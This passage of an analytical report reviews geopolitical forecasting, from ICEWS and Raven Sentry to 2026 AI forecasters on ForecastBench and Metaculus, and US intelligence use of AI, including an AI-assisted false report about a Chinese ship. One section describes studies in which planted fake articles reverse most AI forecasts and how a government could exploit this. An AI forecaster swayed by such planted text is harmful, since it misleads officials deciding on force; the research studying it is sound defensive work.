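These scores are excellent, but they count every month in which a crisis was under way, and it is easy to predict that a long war will continue for another month. A forecaster who predicted each month that every current insurgency would continue and no new one would start would also score very well. The scores alone don't show how much the models improved on that.

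Ward and colleagues also ran a stricter test on insurgencies in the first three months of 2011, using data that had not existed when they built the model. The model gave the highest probabilities to the Philippines and India, which both had insurgencies. Both had long been fighting Maoist guerrillas, so these forecasts would not have surprised any commander. The model also gave Nepal a fairly high probability, but Nepal had no insurgent events. The one event it missed, in Cambodia, may have been part of a border clash with Thailand that the software misclassified.

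The team also combined the five forecasts into a probability that a country would have a crisis of any kind, and this number ran too high. If each of the five has a 25% chance, the formula gives

1 − (1 − 0.25)⁵ ≈ 76%.

The formula is correct only if the five are independent. Rebellion, insurgency and ethnic violence tend to occur together, so it counts the same conflict several times. The CIA's Bayesian analysts risked the same error when several reports repeated one speech.

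### From DARPA to Strategic Command

ICEWS got further into regular service than any of the American crowd forecasting projects. In the project's first phase, Lockheed Martin's models passed accuracy targets set in advance. The Pacific and Southern Commands tried out the system in 2010 and 2011. The Office of Naval Research then paid for a worldwide version, and by 2013 the Duke team was forecasting six months ahead (Ward 2013, *Toward a New Generation of Conflict Prediction*).

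The Navy's money mattered because ICEWS was slow to move out of research. Ward and colleagues wrote in April 2012 that parts of it were on their way into the planning network of Strategic Command, which is responsible for America's nuclear forces. According to *Data Analytics Programs Help Predict Global Unrest*, an article from about 2015 by the military communications association AFCEA, ICEWS had only that year become a programme of record, with a regular place in the defence budget. The version at Strategic Command was classified. By then the system had 100 models covering 177 countries, and a news story reached the database within 10 to 15 minutes. A public version of the data appeared in March 2015. According to a guess in a post at the NYU Center for Data Science, ICEWS had cost about as much as the National Science Foundation spent on all international relations and comparative politics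 research over the same years.

The best-known success was in Paraguay, where parliament abruptly removed the president in June 2012. AFCEA reports that analysts using ICEWS had forecast a possible domestic political crisis there three months earlier. This is a better example than the Philippines because hardly anyone was watching Paraguay. But the source is a manager at Lockheed Martin, and one correct forecast among 177 countries does not show how many other countries were given the same warning and had no crisis.

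Duck of Minerva's *Political Models vs. Current Events* (2011) quotes a Wired article from the week Egypt's president fell. The article reported that military and intelligence agencies had spent more than $125 million over three years on models of unrest, with no sign that any of them had predicted the upheaval. Predictive Heuristics' *Prediction versus Explanation* (2013), a post by members of the Duke team, replied that ICEWS had covered only Asia at the time. This is a fair defence of the model, but a weaker defence of the decision to leave Egypt out of $125 million of forecasting work.

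Ciocca and colleagues say ICEWS shut down in 2018 but give no reason. DARPA had handed the project over years earlier, so a later contract may have ended that year. Readers can't tell from the date what happened to the classified version.

### Raven Sentry

American forces in Afghanistan built a much narrower system, Raven Sentry, between about 2019 and 2021 to warn of insurgent attacks. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) cites its predictions of Taliban attacks as evidence of the "clear advantages" AI could bring to forecasting. The example comes from an article in The Economist and is given without error rates, so it is weak support for that claim.

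A system of this kind does have one large advantage over the task force's model, which is that attacks in a war are common. Suppose, with invented figures, that insurgents attack a given town in 30% of weeks. A model that is right 80% of the time in both directions will then be right in

(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%

of its alarms, compared with 7.5% for collapsing states. Frequent attacks also let the builders learn within weeks whether the warnings were any good. Here too, though, a warning that leads soldiers to deter an attack goes down as a false alarm.

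The tool was built for one command in the Afghanistan war, so after the withdrawal in August 2021 it had no American troops there to warn, however accurate it was.

### Why the models met less resistance than markets

No senator held a news conference about any of these systems, probably because nobody could bet on them. Two DARPA projects offer a close comparison. The agency proposed the Policy Analysis Market and ICEWS less than six years apart, and both were meant to forecast political upheaval in foreign countries. The market, which involved betting, lasted a day after senators noticed it, though its connection to John Poindexter's office also hurt it. ICEWS had no betting and ran for about a decade. But the absence of betting can't explain why a system lasts, since the intelligence agencies' internal market lost its funding even though it used only points and caused no scandal.

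Small audiences are a weaker explanation. In *Fragility, Instability, and the Failure of States* (2008), Marshall, who had belonged to the task force since 1998, attributed its low profile largely to its connection with the CIA. That low profile may have spared the task force some scrutiny. But ICEWS was publicly known. DARPA advertised for it, Wired attacked it, and it later became a programme of record.

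Having a named military user seems to have mattered more. DARPA designed ICEWS for commanders from the start, two commands tested it, and a third adopted it. The CIA managed the task force. No agency was waiting to use the Policy Analysis Market, and the internal market had thousands of users but no owner. The systems that found a user at least left the laboratory, although Raven Sentry shows that having one did not guarantee that a system would last.

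The last explanation is that analysts used the models only to decide where to look. Bill Nolte, a former senior CIA official, told AFCEA that such technology was a good aid but could not replace analysts. Balakrishnan and colleagues still recommend this arrangement for AI, with model outputs as "data points for the analyst rather than a source of finished intelligence". It suits models whose alarms are mostly false. Analysts can also leave out forecasts they dislike, so they have less reason to oppose the models.

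The best inside evidence suggests that many people ignored such models. In *Estimating State Instability*, published in the CIA's own journal, Margolis (2012) credited the task force's model and ICEWS with success rates of around 80%, but judged that the weaknesses of such models kept them "out of most important decisions". They gave the probability of a crisis but not its likely shape or consequences, so policymakers had nothing to plan with. Few passed his "warm Pepsi test" of telling leaders something they couldn't get from a bright undergraduate in return for a warm Pepsi. Leaders already knew to worry about Somalia, for example. Agencies also had plenty of country experts but few statisticians who could explain how infant mortality was related to coups.

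Margolis was promoting a rival method based on expert judgment, so he had a reason to criticize the models harshly. His complaint that they lacked detail is still sound, and greater accuracy would not have resolved it. Experts may also have disregarded the models when they were useful. fp21's review describes an experiment in which forecasters with national security experience were more likely than others to ignore good advice from an algorithm, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of the non-experts.

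## How accurate AI forecasters are on geopolitical questions

The CIA task force's model and ICEWS could forecast only the few kinds of crisis their builders had data on, but an AI forecaster will answer almost any precisely worded question. In 2026 the best AI forecasters caught up with superforecasters on public test questions, but those questions differ in important ways from the ones officials ask.

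### From a question to a probability

An AI forecaster starts with a question, its background and the rules for settling it, then searches for recent news. Cassi AI's system, for example, writes smaller questions and search queries, then filters the results for relevance and date, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

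Next the model reasons towards a probability. Metaculus gives all its own test bots the same instructions. Before giving a probability, the model must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be no and one way it could be yes. Metaculus also tells it that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. Some systems also give the model a figure to start from. The one in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) supplies a base rate (how often such events have happened before) for questions about data series, and the current market price for questions from prediction markets.

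A single run can go wrong by chance, so most systems forecast each question several times and combine the answers. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* uses five runs. According to *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026), AIA Forecaster uses ten agents that each run up to six searches. A supervising model then looks for points on which the agents disagree and searches again. The supervising model's forecast replaces the agents' average only when that model is highly confident.

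The last step is often a statistical correction that pushes the combined forecast away from 50%, as the Good Judgment Project's formula did. Language models are corrected because they hedge, as *AIA Forecaster* (2025), the technical report on that system, points out. The right size of correction therefore depends on how cautious the model has been on past questions. The project's reason for the correction was that each forecaster knows something the others don't, which hardly applies to five runs of one model, since they read much the same news.

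The user also gets a written explanation. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a commercial system whether respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes and $8, it answered 7%, with four reasons and 212 sources. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. But an explanation may not account for the number. When Zhang and Stadie gave models two conflicting invented articles, the written reasons mentioned the conflict, but the forecasts were as confident as if there had been none.

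Accuracy depends most on the choice of language model. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) estimates that a good forecasting procedure improves accuracy about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Adding more bots helps only up to a point. In Metaculus' spring 2026 tournament, a team of the ten best bots did clearly better than all 173 bots combined.

### The ForecastBench result

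The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Philip Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from records of armed conflict, economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia. The other half are "market questions" from public forecasting platforms, including the RAND Forecasting Initiative until it closed. Many market questions concern one-off events.

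On 16 July 2026 the institute announced that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives the scores below. ForecastBench adjusts scores for question difficulty and puts them on a scale where 100 is perfect. The last column shows each score converted back to a Brier score.

| Forecaster | ForecastBench score | Equivalent Brier score |
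|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Best specialised AI forecasters | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Ordinary language models | just over 61 | about 0.15 |
| Always answering 50% | 50 | 0.25 |

"Indistinguishable" here means that the test didn't detect a difference in accuracy, which doesn't prove there is none. Cassi's system ranked highest of the AI forecasters. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap like the one observed about 41% of the time. For the leading systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14–16%. A small test can miss a real difference, and the superforecasters had only 57 market questions with known answers. ForecastBench gives those 57 as much total weight as their 521 dataset questions.

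AI systems had caught up with the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and by July the provisional rankings placed 17 entries above the superforecasters. This is less surprising than the result on market questions, because looking up many figures helps with dataset questions. Cassi's system was the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, and by August it led by 76.6 to 75.6.

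### The Metaculus Cup and the professionals

In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. People and AI systems compete in the Cup by forecasting the answers to about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal or whether the United States will attack Iran. In July, forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer contest.

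The contest has only fifty questions, so its results depend a lot on luck. On 20 August, while it was still open, a bot called Laertes had 661 points and the best human had 621, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported these standings but thought such contests were closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head tests. His caution is somewhat more credible because he works with a company that makes AI forecasters. The human field is also weaker than its size suggests. *AI forecasting in 2026* counts 1,130 human entrants in the spring Cup, but only 54 forecasters who answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

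Metaculus runs a better test, in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answer the same questions and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the professionals' average lead in each season.

| Season | Professionals' lead (points per question) |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 |
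| April–June 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

Neither lead in 2026 was statistically significant. Individual professionals still did better than individual bots. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, but in the summer they took only the top four places. In the spring, the professionals led by 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions, and the bots led by 3.5 points on questions with numerical answers. Officials mostly ask yes-or-no questions, but the spring had only 63 of them, too few to establish a lead of that size.

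### Is the comparison fair?

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply to the ForecastBench announcement, objects that the benchmark compared AI systems that improve every month with a human score from July 2024. It adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although the Good Judgment Project had found that teamwork improved accuracy. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the result, but both points are correct. The institute that runs ForecastBench also warns that its adjustment for question difficulty grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

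Comparing the bots with Metaculus's professional forecasters answers much of this objection, because both groups forecast the same questions in the same months. Good Judgment cited Metaculus's assessment that professionals had led every season "by a large margin". That was fair for 2024 and 2025, but the results of the two 2026 seasons don't support it. A team of superforecasters who debate and update their forecasts for weeks might still beat the best AI systems, but nobody has published that comparison.

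The second objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench gives every forecaster the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. One model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its instructions, where exact copying would give 1. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price on the day forecasts were due. That standard is harsh because the price in the instructions was ten days older. But three-quarters of the entries on the public leaderboard would have done at least as well by submitting the old price unchanged.

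Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters seemed to beat the market, each by about 0.02 on the Brier scale. Even these leads could be luck, given how many entries were tested. The humans saw the price too, and one wrote that 36% looked about right. The objection therefore shows that both human and AI scores on market questions depend heavily on the market, not that the comparison favoured AI.

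Nobody runs a market on most of an agency's questions, so an AI forecaster would usually have to work without a market price. On market questions, ForecastBench's own simple models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, and the lower score is barely better than answering 50% every time would earn. Those models lacked the tools of the leading systems, so 51.5 understates what a good AI forecaster could do alone. There is also some evidence that AI forecasts add information to market prices. *AIA Forecaster* found its forecasts "diversifying" to market prices, meaning that the two make partly different mistakes and an average can improve on either. On American interest-rate decisions, however, the Financial Times tested an AI system and found it no better than the market. According to its own explanations, the system had relied heavily on market trackers.

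Good Judgment also criticizes the questions. ForecastBench's market questions included whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and the Metaculus tournament asked how many cars Tesla would deliver. The overall scores combine these with questions about wars and elections. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that models' accuracy varied by subject. In some subjects, it found, adding news reduced accuracy, partly because models gave too much weight to rumours and recent events, which are both common in crises.

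### Eleven moments in the 2026 Middle East conflict

In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested five language models at eleven points between 27 February and 6 March 2026, from the eve of the American and Israeli strikes on Iran to Iran's apology to its neighbours. At each point they gave the models the news published so far and asked three to five questions, 42 in all. The war began after the models' training had ended, so they could not have memorised the outcome. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) had warned in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that leaked outcomes make many tests on past events hard to trust.

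The score in the table is 1 minus the average gap between the probability and the outcome. Answering 50% to everything would score 0.50.

| Subject | Average score |
|---|---|
| Economic shocks | 0.79 |
| Outbreak of fighting | 0.74 |
| Escalation and spread to other countries | 0.67 |
| Political signals and leadership | 0.67 |
| All 42 questions | 0.72 |

The models did best on chains of cause and effect in trade and energy. One identified that insurers could in effect close the Strait of Hormuz by cancelling cover for ships, even if Iran never blocked it. When Qatar stopped producing liquefied gas, the models predicted that Europe and Asia would bid against each other and poorer buyers would run short first. They also applied formal rules well, and treated NATO's collective defence as not applicable because Iran had not attacked a member directly.

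The models did worse at judging what governments would choose to do. On 27 February, the day before the strikes, all of them judged that war was close. But GPT-5.4 and Gemini gave more weight than Claude to reports of progress at talks in Geneva, and judged that Washington might well prefer sanctions and diplomacy. Gemini later put a high probability on Britain joining the war, apparently because opposition politicians were demanding it, although the British government had stayed out of the first strikes.

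The lowest scores came on 3 March, after nine countries had become involved and Israeli troops had entered Lebanon. The models predicted that the war would keep spreading. They averaged 0.55, and two of the five scored below 0.50, presumably because much of the predicted escalation had not happened when the researchers checked. Before the strikes, they all predicted a fairly quick settlement, but by 6 March they were predicting four to eight weeks until a fragile pause and months or years until a lasting agreement.

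This is weak evidence about accuracy. The measure rewards overstatement, as it did in the study of the American internal market, and a small open model tied for the best score. Some economic questions were very easy, such as whether attacks on tankers could make oil prices volatile. Others had no clear test for the answer, and the researchers counted an event that came a week after their cut-off as not having happened. Li and colleagues say they use the scores only to support their reading of the models' reasoning. They did not compare the models with human forecasters, and they put each question to a model only once, without the searches and repeated runs of a full AI forecaster. The difference between subjects is still plausible, and it would be unwelcome for agencies because they need the most help with governments' intentions.

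### What agencies need and the tests barely cover

Officials often want conditional forecasts, such as how a rival will respond if they send warships and if they don't. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts he consulted in November 2026 thought AI systems were still behind the best superforecasters and would improve gradually. Companies already sell conditional forecasts, but the institute's new test of such forecasts was still months from producing results.

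Even a correct conditional forecast doesn't isolate the effect of the decision, and the Policy Analysis Market's prices had the same problem. An AI system can try to isolate that effect by working through many combinations of circumstances, a task that would exhaust a human team. The institute is testing this approach in Freeciv, a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what follows. Success there would be encouraging, but it might not carry over to real governments, which don't follow a game's fixed rules.

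ForecastBench and Metaculus do not test how well models forecast from secret information, because their questions and sources are public. A model might be very good at weighing newspaper reports but poor at judging whether an informer is lying. The closest evidence is from 2013–2014, when the volunteers' market and the cleared traders' market performed about equally well, but that comparison covered only questions that IARPA was willing to show the public.

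Rare events have too little influence on the scores. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%, which means traders consider the outcome nearly certain. A bot that favours the status quo will do well on such questions and may still miss the surprises that an agency exists to catch. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year, and it did. One miss proves little, because one in twenty events given 5% should happen. But Alexander says the best forecasters of both kinds have underestimated AI progress every year, which is harder to attribute to chance.

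More capable models can make worse long-range forecasts when a trend breaks suddenly. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave models series of rising numbers and asked for a range of future values instead of a yes or no. In a test on 1,339 measles seasons from American states before the vaccine, more capable models forecast better two weeks ahead (a correlation of 0.64 between capability and accuracy) but worse twenty weeks ahead (−0.41). They detected accelerating growth sooner but tended to extend it past the point where epidemics peak. One model, given Brazilian price data from the 1980s, wrote that a currency reform might end the hyperinflation but still followed the trend, and its central forecasts were about seven million times too high.

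The fault appeared only when growth was accelerating. Naming the country and start date removed it for covid-19, but labels had no effect for hyperinflation. It would matter to an agency forecasting refugee numbers or the spread of a disease. The agency might not notice it, because the more capable models looked better when Merrill and colleagues turned the same forecasts into yes-or-no answers. Forecasts over several years remain almost untested. For example, the questions in Metaculus's spring tournament all had answers by May.

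The best-documented weakness of AI forecasters is their vulnerability to false news. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) added invented articles to the archive that three small AI forecasters searched when answering 500 ForecastBench questions. A single article flipped 56% of the forecasts it could have flipped, moving them to the other side of 50%. With five articles, the Brier score of the most accurate forecaster rose from 0.18 to 0.37, much worse than answering 50% every time. Attributing the articles to a major news agency rather than an obscure website made no difference.

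Larger models were no safer than smaller ones. Zhang and Stadie found that a single invented article reversed 74–82% of the forecasts that contradicted it when leading models read it. The researchers also rebuilt two of the top ForecastBench systems, AIA Forecaster and xAI's, from published descriptions. Because these systems search widely, they found the planted article in about 90% of runs. On political questions, it reversed 63% of one system's opposing forecasts and 74% of the other's. The two strongest published defences together stopped small attacks but not larger ones, and they threw out 39% of the genuine news. One of them works only for an operator who controls the news archive. An agency could build such an archive, so it would be better placed to defend its forecasts than a public service that searches the open web.

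Critics of the Policy Analysis Market feared the same kind of deception, but a manipulator of that market would have had to risk money. Planting an article costs almost nothing, and its effect may not show up in a forecaster's accuracy record. In Zhang and Stadie's tests, average accuracy barely changed, because the invented stories improved forecasts when they happened to point toward the correct outcome and worsened them when they didn't. A government preparing a surprise attack would know the correct outcome and could plant a story pointing away from it. It would need to mislead the forecaster on only one question, which would hardly affect an average over several hundred.

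## AI in US intelligence analysis in 2025 and 2026

A government that plants a false story to skew an AI forecast gains little unless officials rely on that forecast. Public accounts describe American intelligence agencies making wide and growing use of AI to find, translate and write up information, but not to forecast events.

### Search, summary and drafting

The CIA was using AI on text before chatbots became common. According to Fortune (2024), when Linda Weissgold was deputy director for analysis, a post she left in 2023, the agency used algorithms to translate documents and to alert off-duty analysts to events. The alerts could not include details, which were classified, but they let analysts know there was something to come in and look at.

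Intelligence staff then began using generative AI to search and summarize material. OODA Loop's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* describes an experiment by a Marine unit on three ships in the Pacific. The unit's intelligence staff used a Pentagon-funded tool to go through thousands of unclassified articles, reports, images and videos from the countries where they were operating. Two officers said the tool made the work much faster.

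In April 2025, Balakrishnan and colleagues wrote that people still did most of the work of strategic warning and that agencies had not adopted AI tools on a large scale. They thought this approach was slow and limited in how many sources it could cover, but that it made clear who was accountable for a judgment. In January 2026, the Pentagon was planning to give leading AI models to all three million of its civilian and military staff, at every level of classification.

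These uses differ from forecasting in how easily someone can catch a mistake.

| Task | What the AI system produces | How an analyst can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | English text | Ask a linguist to compare it with the original |
| Alerts | A prompt to look at an item | Open the item |
| Search and summary | Selected documents and a digest | Read the documents |
| Drafting | A report in the standard format | Compare each claim with its source |
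| Forecasting | A probability | Wait for outcomes and score many forecasts |

An analyst with time can check an AI translation or summary the same day, but an agency needs a scored record of past AI forecasts before it starts using them.

Some people in the field expected AI to move towards prediction. Weissgold thought its "killer app" would be war-gaming, which explores what an opponent might do without necessarily estimating the probability. Anshu Roy, the chief executive of Rhombus Power, went further, telling Fortune that the most potent use would be predicting what adversaries are likely to do. His company's system uses more than 5,000 data streams in 250 languages, and Balakrishnan and colleagues cite its reportedly accurate predictions of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But Roy sells the system, and one correct warning is weak evidence of its reliability without a count of its false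 warnings.

None of these accounts describes an American agency including an AI system's probability in finished intelligence. This is only weak evidence that no agency does so, because most finished intelligence is secret and an agency would have little reason to announce the practice. The internal prediction market ran for ten years before outsiders had any estimate of how often analysts cited it, and that estimate came from one person.

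### Moving fast

CIA Director John Ratcliffe wants the agency to accept more risk with AI. In the summer of 2026 he said, "We have to move fast. We have to be aggressive", and argued that no approach to new technology is risk-free (DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). He promised to take "smart risks" and to "course correct".

Support from senior leaders matters, as William Colby's did for the CIA's Bayesian experiments. Ratcliffe is also right that waiting has drawbacks, since an agency learns little about a tool it never uses. But an agency can correct its mistakes only if it finds out about them. Complaints from linguists may be enough to reveal a translation tool's errors, but someone has to check forecasts against outcomes. The American agencies have not done this systematically even for their own analysts' forecasts.

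In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, released an AI Acceleration Strategy meant to make the military an "AI-first" force. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the strategy's aims include using AI to support decisions from campaign planning to the final steps of a strike, and turning intelligence into military capabilities faster. The Pentagon has kept its older principles, which require AI systems to be traceable, reliable and governable, and make staff responsible for using appropriate judgment.

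The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon office chosen in 2022 to oversee the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Individual commands have their own safety rules, which provide another safeguard, but the rules differ between commands, and a false report can pass from one command to another.

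### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report that circulated across the American military falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report nearly led to an armed boarding, as Lillis and Cohen reported for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026).

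Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) summarises CNN's account of how the mistaken intelligence report was produced. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, and circulated the result. It isn't clear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or built for the government. A former senior official said the two are not necessarily very different.

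The military prepared to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said military planes were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered that the analyst had used AI to produce it, and found the chatbot's mistake. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* attributes the discovery to an analyst, but the CNN text quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) attributes it to officials.

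All four sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to a request for comment either. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". It is hard to assess whether the report was entirely false, because CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. The claim that it almost started a war is one person's opinion, although boarding a Chinese ship by force would clearly have been dangerous.

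The report made a claim about what was already in the ship's hold, and officials could check that claim against the underlying intelligence. The episode therefore provides no evidence about how well AI systems forecast. If the report had instead given an 80% chance that the ship would deliver nuclear components to Iran by June, officials could have questioned the reasoning, but no document in their files could have shown that the right figure was 8%.

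A single case also cannot show that AI makes false reports more common. In 1993, before analysts had chatbots, American officials insisted that a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, but an inspection in a Saudi port found none. To learn whether AI makes such errors more common, the military would have to compare error rates in reports written with and without it. Torres (2026), in *Erroneous AI-Generated Military Report Nearly Leads to U.S. Action Against Chinese Vessel*, relays claims by CNN's sources that other such errors had occurred and that younger analysts tend to trust these tools uncritically. That would fit research described by Defense One (2026), in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results, but it gives no error rate.

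Readers recognise finished intelligence by its layout and style. In this case, AI put the analyst's findings into that format, apparently without the review that readers would have assumed. Schuler suggests that the familiar format made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers could also place unearned trust in an AI forecast written up in the same way.

The rarity of nuclear cargoes was also a reason to doubt the claim, as rarity was with the models of state collapse. Suppose, with invented figures, that one suspicious cargo in 1,000 contains nuclear components, and that a chatbot always recognises these but also misidentifies one harmless cargo in 100. Only about one alarm in eleven will then be right. An estimate like this beside the claim might have led someone to check the report before the planes took off. Although the cargo's contents were a matter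 of fact, a probability would have been useful because the officials were uncertain about them.

CNN found that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different orders, with no single standard for verifying their output. Days after the story, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked Hegseth and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate (IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026)). They also wanted an inquiry into reports that an AI targeting system had used outdated map data in a strike on Minab, in Iran. The senators' statement did not independently establish either failure.

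The senators wrote that strong standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No agency could meet that standard for errors of any kind. A more practical rule would require someone other than the author to check the sources of a report that used AI before it goes out, at least when the report might lead to the use of force. There is no public evidence that the military has adopted such a rule since the spring.

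### Delegation and speed

In September 2026, the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* published *AI and Expertise* by William Martin, the pen name of a counterintelligence analyst. Martin defines intelligence as delegation. A policymaker can't sit in on another country's deliberations, and a military planner can't inspect an enemy's missiles, so they have an intelligence service observe and interpret for them.

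If that is right, an analyst who uses AI to interpret evidence is delegating a task that had already been delegated to the analyst. In the case of the Chinese ship, commanders relied on an analyst who relied on a chatbot. They could ask the analyst how anyone knew what the cargo was, but an analyst who had not examined the evidence separately could only give the chatbot's answer.

Forecasts make this problem worse because an AI forecaster's written reasons may not account for the number it gives. Robert Gates, by contrast, could tell President Bush why he should take the warning of a Soviet coup seriously. Still, people sensibly rely on methods they can't inspect if the results are good enough. A pilot relies on a weather forecast without understanding the model behind it, because meteorologists have checked many such forecasts against the weather. A long record of scored forecasts could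 justify the same reliance on an AI forecaster, though only for questions similar to those in the record.

In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that digital systems have sped up the gathering and presentation of intelligence and changed how analysts form judgments. When a system rewards fast, readable work, analysts gradually find it harder to reach a deeper understanding or to withhold judgment when the evidence is thin. Nobody intends this, and it rarely causes an immediate error. Edmondson wants analysts to choose their approach to a problem explicitly rather than drift into the one the software favours.

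The ship report was quick and easy to read, but it caused an immediate error rather than the slow decline Edmondson describes. That decline would be much harder to detect, since each report would look fine. One way to look for it would be to have analysts record numerical probabilities every month, so that their managers could see whether accuracy and calibration worsened after a new system arrived. Managers would need to allow for some years being harder to predict than others, for example by having a few analysts continue to work without the system. Without such a record, Edmondson's argument is plausible but hard to prove or refute.

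*Software-Defined Intelligence*, by Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, argues that generative AI is increasing the pressure for radical change in how US intelligence agencies work. The paper proposes investments and new policies to bring about that change, and warns that without them the agencies risk becoming obsolete before they realize it.

This fear is reasonable for forecasts. An official can already ask a commercial AI forecaster a precise question and get a probability with reasons in minutes, whereas an agency may take days to produce a judgment in words. If the official starts to rely on the commercial answer, the agency's caution will only have kept people with access to secret intelligence from checking it. The agencies could guard against this by learning to test and correct AI forecasts, which is a much smaller change than rebuilding all their work around software.

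### Two plans for forecasting

Balakrishnan and colleagues wrote their plan for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank on technology and national security, and a research centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute. They found in April 2025 that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical crises. They said this was because crises are rare, the data on them are patchy, and individuals' decisions can be impulsive or deliberately hidden. As an example of an individual who changed history, the report cites the Tunisian fruit seller who set himself on fire and triggered the Arab Spring.

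They saw two promising uses for AI. One was to track the signs of coming conflict with more kinds of data. The other was to work out possible consequences immediately after a shock, particularly in places that intelligence services usually neglect. They proposed that the United States and Britain work towards both in three phases:

1. Collect data on past events to a shared standard, including attempts to measure leaders' intentions and grievances.
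2. Build a set of separate models, some from government and some from industry, whose results analysts compare with one another. Technicians would keep retraining the models and adjusting their weights.
3. Combine everything into one simulation of the world and run it thousands of times to see how wars might start.

The second phase is the most convincing. Using separate models avoids having to combine data at different classification levels in one system, and analysts can treat disagreement between the models as a reason for caution. This phase would also produce forecasts that an agency could score.

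The third phase is much riskier because a simulation can give a precise but wrong estimate. If war breaks out in 3,000 of 10,000 runs, the estimate is 30%, and the uncertainty due to chance is less than one percentage point either way. But if the designers have misjudged how a leader reacts to threats, the real chance might be 10%, and another million runs would still produce about 30%. The KGB's model had a similar weakness because its weights were untested.

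Part of the argument for starting with data is also out of date. The AI forecasters that caught up with professionals on public questions in 2026 used general language models that read the news, not a new international database of conflict. Better data would still help with neglected countries, where there is less news, and with secret sources. But an agency can now test an AI forecaster on its own questions before the first phase is finished.

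In May 2026, RAND published a much more modest proposal by Stebbins and colleagues. It covers forecasting methods in general, not just AI, and recommends combining them with structured techniques that analysts already use, such as scenario planning (describing several ways a situation could develop) and red teaming (having some analysts argue from the adversary's side). Forecasting would add well-defined questions and explicit probabilities.

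In a hypothetical example of how the combination could work, analysts describe three futures for a ceasefire. They then choose an early sign, the withdrawal of artillery by March, and estimate how likely it would be in each future.

| Scenario | Initial probability | Chance of withdrawal by March | Probability after a withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceasefire holds | 50% | 60% | 73% |
| Ceasefire collapses | 30% | 10% | 7% |
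| The sides renegotiate it | 20% | 40% | 20% |

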